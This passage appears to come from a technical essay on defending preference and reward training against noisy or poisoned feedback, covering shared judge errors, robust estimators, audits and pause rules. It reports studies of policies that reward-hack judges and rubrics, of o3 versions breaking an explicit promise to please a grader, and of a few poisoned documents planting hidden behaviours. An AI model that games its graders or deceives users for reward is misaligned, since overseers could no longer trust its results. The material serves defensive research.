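Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step, as in that experiment, and 2% of them use a trick that a judge accepts 60% of the time. The trick then earns about three rewards per step. If five judges must all approve and their errors are independent, it earns about 0.4. If all five wrongly accept the same responses, it still earns about three. In the main runs, no trick took hold if it started below 1.9 rewards per step. The panel would therefore have blocked the trick if the judges' errors were independent, but would have had no effect if the judges shared the same errors.

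The effect of an error also depends on how many prompts it covers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each, keeping the checker's error rate the same in all runs. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this to 2.5%, because training penalised that answer on the other 63 problems and the model used the same parameters for all of them. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the figure ended at 16% on average, and with a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points.

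In a second test, the checker accepted both kinds of wrong answer. Removing the one that worked on every question left the model 8 points more accurate than removing an equal number of scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate at the higher learning rate. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and results varied between runs, so these figures may not carry over to language models. But the test shows that two sets of feedback with the same ε can have very different effects.

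*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives evidence from larger models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged newly satisfied and had three stronger models from different companies check those judgments. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better checker in place of GPT-4o-mini, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The better checker made about a seventh as many errors, but it made the same kinds of errors, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, in nearly the same proportions.

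A policy may also learn to work out what its graders reward, instead of finding their errors by trial and error. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

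The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though more clearly in some tests than in others. The experiment planted beliefs about graders and did not test whether the model exploits real errors that several graders share. But a model that acts on such beliefs could exploit a shared error as soon as it inferred it, without first making mistakes that would warn developers.

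### A few labels can decide a rare topic

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 100 concern one rare disease. If the honest labels on that disease are unanimous, an attacker who reverses 51 of them changes the majority on every such question, although ε is only 0.051%. In general, a topic that makes up a fraction q of the data has a breakdown point of about q/2 of the whole dataset, which is 0.05% here, compared with 50% for the median of a single set of ratings.

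The guarantees for robust learning still hold in this case because they concern averages. If questions about the disease are 0.1% of a policy's prompts, giving the worst possible answer to all of them loses at most 0.1% of the total reward, but people with the disease bear all of that loss. Ordinary tests would probably not detect this, since overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

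Studies of deliberately poisoned data suggest that small numbers of bad examples can have large effects. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour in a model trained with DPO. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which the effect of poisoned preference data grew log-linearly with its share. On that pattern, cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% reduces the effect by only as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%. The effect therefore grows fastest when the share is near zero, which is where graceful degradation requires it to grow slowly.

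In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest study of this kind at the time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 bad documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. The number of bad examples also mattered much more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

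The bad examples were documents and example answers rather than preference labels, and the behaviour in the main experiment was harmless. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Further training on clean data also weakened the effect in some tests. Still, the result supports counting bad labels as a corruption budget C instead of a fraction. If 250 bad examples do the same harm in a large dataset as in a small one, adding clean data to the dataset doesn't reduce that harm.

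### How the three defences fare

Robust learning rules can make a shared error worse. In the survey where over 60% of people confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a rule that dropped the least popular 40% of answers would have removed nearly everyone who was right. Trimming also does little against false labels that are consistent with each other, and all 100 labels on the disease could be false in a consistent way. Capping the weight of labels on unfamiliar pairs protects a rare topic better, but it limits honest labels on that topic just as much as false ones.

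Reward models that report uncertainty give little warning of errors that raters share, but they are more likely to warn of errors on rare topics. A measure of distance from the training data will be high for a disease with few labels, whether or not those labels are correct. Calibrated intervals, however, can miss every rating on a topic that makes up 5% of the data, because their coverage holds only on average.

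Of robust learning, abstention and escalation, only escalation can correct errors that raters share or that concentrate on a few questions, and the case has to reach a reviewer who doesn't share the mistake. A random audit may not find the case, since a sample of 300 labels has only a 26% chance of including one from a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data.

### Evidence of a different kind

The variance formula shows that adding one judge with independent errors can reduce error more than adding any number of similar judges. With ten judges and ρ = 0.5, the error variance is 0.55s², and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.5s². Adding one equally accurate judge whose errors are independent of theirs, and weighting the two sources optimally, reduces it to about 0.35s². Kohli makes a similar point about the nine AI judges: halving the correlation between their errors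 would raise their value from 2.2 independent votes to 3.5, while adding judges without limit would raise it only to about 2.6.

The best independent evidence is a fact that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, such as a known answer or the result of running a program. In the mathematics experiment, Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer on a random 10% of the prompts, and accuracy no longer collapsed. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The reward formula may explain why so few known answers were enough. The policy gains about 0.1 points by raising the evaluator's confidence from 90% to 99%, but loses about 6.8 if the evaluator knows the answer and its confidence drops to 0.1%.

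Errors that judges share are harder to measure on subjects without known answers. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible standards of quality. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers would need such a standard most. Errors in a noisy standard also look exactly like an error common to all the judges. Two standards with independent errors would make it possible to separate the two, but even on mathematics, a useful estimate of the shared error would have required about 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers had 80.

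Changing what judges are asked can help, as well as changing the judge. In the medical and science experiments, strong judges who used the lists of criteria preferred the trained policy to the original model, while strong judges who rated the answers without the lists preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The lists rewarded including things and barely covered those faults, so every judge who followed them made the same mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They had the policy write answers while it could see the criteria, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers when it couldn't see them. This measure closely tracked the stronger models' scores (a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97), even when GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising.

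### Modelling when raters err

Developers sometimes know in advance which questions raters are likely to get wrong. Suppose raters compare short, accurate answers with long, mistaken ones. They choose the accurate answer 80% of the time when they can check the facts, but only 40% of the time when they can't. If half the questions are of each type, accurate answers get 60% of the votes, and an ordinary reward model scores them 0.41 higher than the mistaken ones. A model trained only on votes from questions raters can check scores them 1.39 higher.

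A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's vote is likely to match what the rater really values. In a setting where raters were prone to mistakes, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. Unlike trimming, this approach can correct an error that most raters make.

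The correction's accuracy depends on how well the developers know the raters. That knowledge has to come from something other than the votes, such as questions with known answers or judgements from people who had time to check. A model of careless or ignorant raters is also a poor guide to an attacker's behaviour, because an attacker can cast false votes on the questions where the model predicts that raters will be reliable.

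### Audits by topic

Developers can find concentrated errors by dividing the labels into topics and auditing a random sample from each. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a trusted reviewer disputes 28% of honest labels and 72% of reversed ones. If the reviewer checks 20 labels on each topic and developers investigate any topic with 11 or more disputes, they will catch about 97% of the topics where saboteurs supplied every label. They will also investigate about 1% of the honest topics. For 200 topics, this takes 4,000 reviews and produces about two false alarms. A random audit of the whole dataset would need about 200,000 reviews, on average, to include 20 labels from a topic that makes up 0.01% of the data.

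Partial corruption is harder to catch. If saboteurs supplied half of a topic's labels, the reviewer would dispute about 50% of them, and the same rule would flag the topic only 41% of the time. The audit also works only if the developers' topics match the attacker's. A hundred false labels about one company's products could go unnoticed in a "shopping" category, and a hidden behaviour may depend on a detail that no list of topics includes.

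Developers can also sort errors by type of response, based on what the policy already does. Li and colleagues recommend checking whether the wrong answers that a checker accepts are ones the model tends to give on many prompts. Developers can use the product that Lyu and colleagues calculated to decide which errors to address first, and can estimate it before training by sampling the policy and testing the judge. But it predicts only which error the policy will exploit first. In several runs, the policy later switched to another kind of empty answer that the judge accepted more readily, so developers would have to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

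## What protection costs, and how the three defences combine

Developers have to decide how much protection to use before they know whether anyone has tampered with the feedback. If the raters were honest, every defence makes training somewhat worse or more expensive. Whether a defence is worth using depends on how much damage unprotected training would suffer, and how likely that damage is.

### The price in statistics

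When ratings are clean and normally distributed, the average is the best method. The median's efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%, so it needs 57% more ratings to match the average's precision.

Huber's estimator sacrifices much less precision. Within k standard deviations of the current estimate, a rating's influence on the estimate grows with its distance, as it does for the average. Beyond k standard deviations, the influence stays constant. A very large k gives the average, and a k close to zero gives the median. The next table gives the worst possible shift in standard deviations, assuming that developers know the spread of honest ratings.

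| Method | Efficiency on clean data | Extra ratings needed | Worst shift, 10% bad ratings | Worst shift, 20% bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 64% | 57% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Huber, k = 0.7 | 84% | 19% | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 95% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Huber, k = 2 | 99% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Average | 100% | none | unlimited | unlimited |

Statisticians often choose k = 1.345. Moving from the average to this setting takes 5% more ratings and caps the damage. Moving from there to the median takes about ten times as many extra ratings and lowers the worst shift at 10% contamination only from 0.18 to 0.14.

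The precision lost by using a robust method also shrinks as data accumulate. With 10,000 ratings, chance moves the average by about 0.010 standard deviations and the median by about 0.0125. That difference is tiny beside a possible shift of 0.14, so for a large set of numerical ratings even the median adds little error.

### The price in training

No such formula exists for preference training, so the loss from protection has to be measured in experiments. Yang and colleagues tested what trimming does to clean labels by setting Trim-K to drop 30% of the Reddit comparisons when none had been flipped. The resulting policy had a KL divergence of 0.018 from one trained on all the labels, and for Soft-Trim-K the divergence was 0.007. For comparison, flipping 30% of the labels at random moved an unprotected policy by 0.041.

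Part of that drawback comes from dropping the most influential pairs. In versions with an added penalty on parameter changes, dropping the same number of random pairs instead left the policy 0.009 closer to the clean one. But when an attacker had flipped the most influential pairs, dropping random pairs left the policy 0.028 further from the clean one.

When no label flips are added, methods that correct the labels can perform much worse than ordinary training, or no worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* trained Pythia-1B on HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, with no added flips. Ordinary DPO beat the starting model 87.0% of the time, FA-DPO 88.7%, rDPO 77.3%, and ROPO, which combines a noise-aware loss with filtering, 70.5%. *PLC-DPO* tested six robust methods against ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, also without added flips. Four of them won 50.2% of comparisons or fewer, while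 ROPO won 59.6% and PLC-DPO 60.7%. ROPO was therefore the worst of the methods on one dataset and among the best on the other. A defence can improve on ordinary training in these tests because datasets without added flips still contain mistakes.

Discounting uncertain scores lowers the scores of good but unusual responses, and in Ono and colleagues' summarisation tests the ensemble penalty did worse than no protection. Abstaining wastes data. Skipping a random 30% of clean labels increases the random error by about 20%, and skipping the hard cases can do more harm because they are often the informative ones. When feedback arrives during training, protection adds regret, and tolerating more than about √T flips raises the regret on clean feedback.

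Escalation takes reviewers' time. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) expresses the cost of a review as a fraction c of the loss it prevents, so a case is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong exceeds c. Poor probability estimates add to the total cost. In one of the paper's test settings, with c = 0.2, the lowest achievable cost was 0.165 of the loss, but estimates combined by a common rule raised it to 0.182, about 10% more. At c = 0.5 the rules for combining estimates tied, because the decision then depended only on which side of 50% the estimate fell.

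### What unprotected training loses

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made the first systematic measurements for language models in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a small model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. They treated a larger model's preferences as the true ones, which let them add a known amount of noise. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time, but at 50% training made it worse.

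Gao and colleagues put the noise in real preference data at 20% to 40%, higher than the 5% to 20% in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Part of the gap probably comes from how they define noise, because they count any disagreement with a reference judgement, such as an expert's. They also found that dropping the pairs with the least confident labels helped against some types of noise, but that a stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage and sometimes added to it. A stronger penalty did soften the collapse in the earlier example with two responses, but the result from that example may not carry over to real models.

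Their three types of noise did similar harm when applied at the same rate, but none of them targeted a particular style of response. *When Human Preferences Flip* made the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair, and the results on HH_Golden were much worse. The next table gives percentages for Pythia-1B.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, test pairs ranked correctly | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
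| DPO, win rate | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| ROPO, win rate | 70.5 | 81.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| FA-DPO, win rate | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 78.6 |

With 10% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, DPO's win rate fell by 53 points, to well below the untrained model's. On UltraFeedback, the same share of flips lowered it by only 7 points. The paper attributes the difference to HH_Golden's preferred and rejected answers coming from distinct distributions, which makes it easier for a model trained on flipped pairs to overfit to the wrong pattern.

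Developers who check only how well a model ranks held-out pairs could miss most of the damage from noisy labels. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO's ranking accuracy on HH_Golden fell by only 5 points, but its answers got much worse. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. As label noise increased, win rates fell, but test accuracy rose slightly for one version of its method and fell marginally for the other.

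### Where ordinary training tolerates noise

Random errors that change from one training step to the next do surprisingly little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model, to write short Python programs, using tests on each program to set the reward. With probability p, they inverted every test result for the whole group of programs written for a prompt. The model scored 0.49 out of 1 before training and 0.89 after training with no inverted results. Up to p = 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the error-free result. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. Each average comes from only a few runs, so the true loss at p = 20% could be nearly three points.

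Inverting every result in a group reverses the sign of each program's advantage, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 20%, it still has the correct sign and 60% of its clean size. Errors on individual programs or tests do more damage because they change how the programs within a group compare. At p = 10%, such errors led to final scores between 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.88 for clean training, though from only two runs each. When a small AI judge predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the best score was only 0.70.

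*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general condition for when a model can learn from noisy rewards that mark answers right or wrong. The condition depends on J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, noise mainly slows learning. If J is zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and if J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common. A checker that accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.3, so training should still work, but more slowly.

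Errors that are the same each time the model sees a question are harder to average out. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with wrong reference answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Earlier work had reported smaller losses when all the answers were supposed to be wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. Five improved training algorithms, including one designed to correct for noise, did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the answers were wrong.

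Real mistakes were just as harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples in which people had translated questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that contained errors. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected set. In this case, fixing the data improved accuracy far more than any change of algorithm they tried.

### A break-even rule

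Let q be the probability that the feedback is compromised. It is different from ε, the share of bad labels. Protection costs c if the feedback is clean, and avoids a net loss of b if it is compromised. The expected benefit is qb and the expected cost is (1 − q)c. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

q > c / (b + c).

If c = 1 and b = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) derives an equivalent formula in which b is the loss without protection minus the loss that remains with it. If compromised feedback causes a loss of 25 without protection and 5 with it, b is 20. The threshold therefore depends on how much the defence reduces the loss, not on the full loss of 25.

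Yang and colleagues' results show how much b depends on the attack. The next table applies the rule to these results, using distance from the clean policy as the loss and assuming that 30% of the labels in a compromised dataset are flipped.

| Defence | Cost on clean labels | Threshold for random flips | Threshold for flips of the most influential pairs | Threshold for flips towards a target policy |
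|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim-K | 0.018 | 90% | 12% | never worthwhile |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.007 | 64% | 7% | never worthwhile |
| Trim-K plus penalty | 0.080 | never worthwhile | 52% | 32% |

Trimming made the targeted attack more damaging. The policy's distance rose from 0.289 to 0.335 because trimming dropped only 42% of the attacker's flips and also removed sound labels. rDPO was the best defence against random flips, with a distance of 0.010, and the worst against the targeted attack, with a distance of 1.079. A developer who thinks the three attacks are equally likely should use Soft-Trim-K if q exceeds about 25%.

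These thresholds are rough, since a small distance from the clean policy may matter a lot or not at all. They also assume heavy contamination. In Yang and colleagues' tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker could flip 20% to 30% of the labels, but sometimes did worse when the attacker could flip fewer.

### Expected loss or worst case

The break-even rule depends on q, which developers can't calculate from the suspect feedback. They can estimate a rough range from past audits and from what they know about who supplies the labels and who would gain by corrupting them. Protection is worth paying for if the whole range lies above the threshold, but not if it all lies below. If q could be as low as 1% or as high as 10% and the threshold is 4.8%, it makes sense to pay for an audit first.

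Worst-case reasoning ignores q and picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. In the example above, that is always protection, because the most it can lose is 5, compared with 25 without it. If q is really 1%, the expected loss is 1.04 with protection and 0.25 without it, so the cautious developer's expected loss is about four times as large. At q = 10%, protection has the lower expected loss, at 1.4 compared with 2.5.

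Expected loss suits a developer who trains many models, can undo a bad one, and mainly worries about tired raters, who don't become more careless when a pipeline lacks protection. But attackers may well look for unprotected pipelines, so leaving out a defence can raise q. This is a good reason to use worst-case reasoning where sabotage is plausible, especially where a bad model could do irreversible harm.

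### When defences help or hinder each other

Two defences together can do worse than one. When an attacker flipped the most influential pairs, adding the penalty on parameter changes to Trim-K increased the distance to the clean policy from 0.018 to 0.080. Against the targeted attack, adding the penalty reduced that distance from 0.335 to 0.118. The penalty holds the policy near its starting point, which helps when many false labels survive the trimming. If none survive, it only limits what the policy learns from correct labels.

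Correcting labels seems to work best with a form of abstention. PLC-DPO starts with ordinary DPO and gradually adds corrections, weighting each one by the confidence in the label. Across four tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it beat ordinary DPO 59.0% of the time. Without the gradual start and confidence weighting, it won 48.9% of the time. Reducing the weight of doubtful pairs without reversing any won 53.4% of the time.

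### One pipeline at four levels of contamination

The following example pipeline uses invented numbers. A developer buys five votes on each of 2,000 pairs, or 10,000 labels. Every pair has a right answer, which honest raters always find. Compromised votes are always wrong and fall on pairs at random. Trusted reviewers, who are always right, have time for 600 judgements.

The reviewers first check 300 randomly chosen labels, and the developer uses these checks only to estimate the contamination fraction ε. The robust fit takes the majority of each pair's five votes, which is also their median. A pair that splits 3–2 counts as doubtful and goes to a reviewer. Once the remaining 300 reviews run out, the pipeline skips further doubtful pairs. The chance of a 3–2 split is 10ε²(1 − ε)², and the majority is wrong in a fraction ε of those splits. The table gives averages.

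| Compromised labels | 0% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 300 checked | 0 | 15 | 60 | 135 |
| Pairs with a wrong majority | 0 | 2 | 116 | 814 |
| Doubtful pairs | 0 | 45 | 512 | 1,225 |
| Doubtful pairs reviewed | 0 | 45 | 300 | 300 |
| Doubtful pairs skipped | 0 | 0 | 212 | 925 |
| Pairs used in training | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,788 | 1,075 |
| Wrong pairs used in training | 0 | 0 | 13 | 262 |

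If 0% of the feedback is compromised, the protection provides only reassurance. If a review costs as much as ten ordinary labels, the audit adds 30% to the labelling bill. The repeated votes are probably the bigger expense, since 10,000 labels could have covered 10,000 pairs with one vote each. A developer with good reason to trust the raters might refuse to pay for this protection.

At 5%, the majority vote removes nearly all the errors, leaving two wrong pairs. 45 reviews are enough to find both, or about 20 per correction.

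When 20% of answers are wrong, all three defences matter. The vote reduces that share to about 6%, leaving 116 wrong majorities, and the 300 reviews correct 60 of them. Skipping the other 212 doubtful pairs keeps out about 42 more errors but also discards 170 right answers. Fewer than 1% of the pairs that reach training are wrong.

When ε is 45%, the reviewers run out of time with three quarters of the doubtful pairs unreviewed, and many of the clear majorities are wrong. Even after all three defences, 24% of the remaining pairs are still wrong. The audit's 95% range for ε runs from about 39% to 51%, so the developer can't be sure that most labels are right. If ε were 55%, majority voting would make the labels less accurate, because 59% of the majorities would be wrong.

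### When to pause

Pausing means the developer stops updating the policy, looks for the cause and collects better labels. Suppose each right pair adds 1 to the value of training and each wrong pair subtracts 5. Continuing is then worth 2,000 at 0% or 5% contamination, about 1,700 at 20%, and about −500 at 45%. If new labels and the delay together subtract 600, pausing is worth 1,400. The developer should therefore continue at 20% and pause at 45%.

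Pausing and continuing training are equally good when about 25% of labels are wrong, so a simple rule is to pause if more than 75 of the 300 checked labels are wrong. If the true error rate is 20%, this rule pauses training needlessly about 1% of the time. If it is 30%, the rule correctly pauses training about 97% of the time.

The crossing point depends only moderately on the harm from a wrong pair, falling from 28% to 21% as that harm rises from 1 to 20. The loss from pausing can matter more, and raising it from 600 to 1,500 moves the crossing point to about 36%. If no better labels were available and the harm from a wrong pair were only 1, continuing at 45% would still be worth about 550. That agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that training on very noisy labels can beat not training.

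Attackers who concentrate their votes can defeat this rule. If they controlled 5% of the labels, they could cast four false votes on each of 125 pairs. None of those pairs would look doubtful, so all 125 would enter training with the wrong answer, nearly ten times as many as when 20% of labels are corrupted at random. Continuing would be worth 1,250, less than pausing, but the audit would still find only about 15 wrong labels.

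A second trigger would catch this attack. The developer can count the checks in which the reviewer overrules a clear majority (4–1 or 5–0) of a pair's labels. In 300 checks, random contamination of 20% produces about two such cases, and the concentrated attack produces about 19. Pausing at seven or more would rarely cause a false alarm, but it would still miss an attack that targeted only a handful of pairs.

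Both triggers are harder to set with real raters, who make honest mistakes. If honest raters get 17% of pairs wrong, as the summarisation project's agreement rates suggest, about 400 of the 2,000 pairs would split 3–2 even if nobody cheated, more than the 300 reviews could cover. A reviewer who disputes 28% of honest labels, as in the earlier example, would also exceed the limit of 75 disputes on sound data. The developer would need to raise the limit to about 117, the number expected at 25% contamination. At 20% contamination the expected number is 110, which is too close to 117 for 300 checks to tell the two rates apart.
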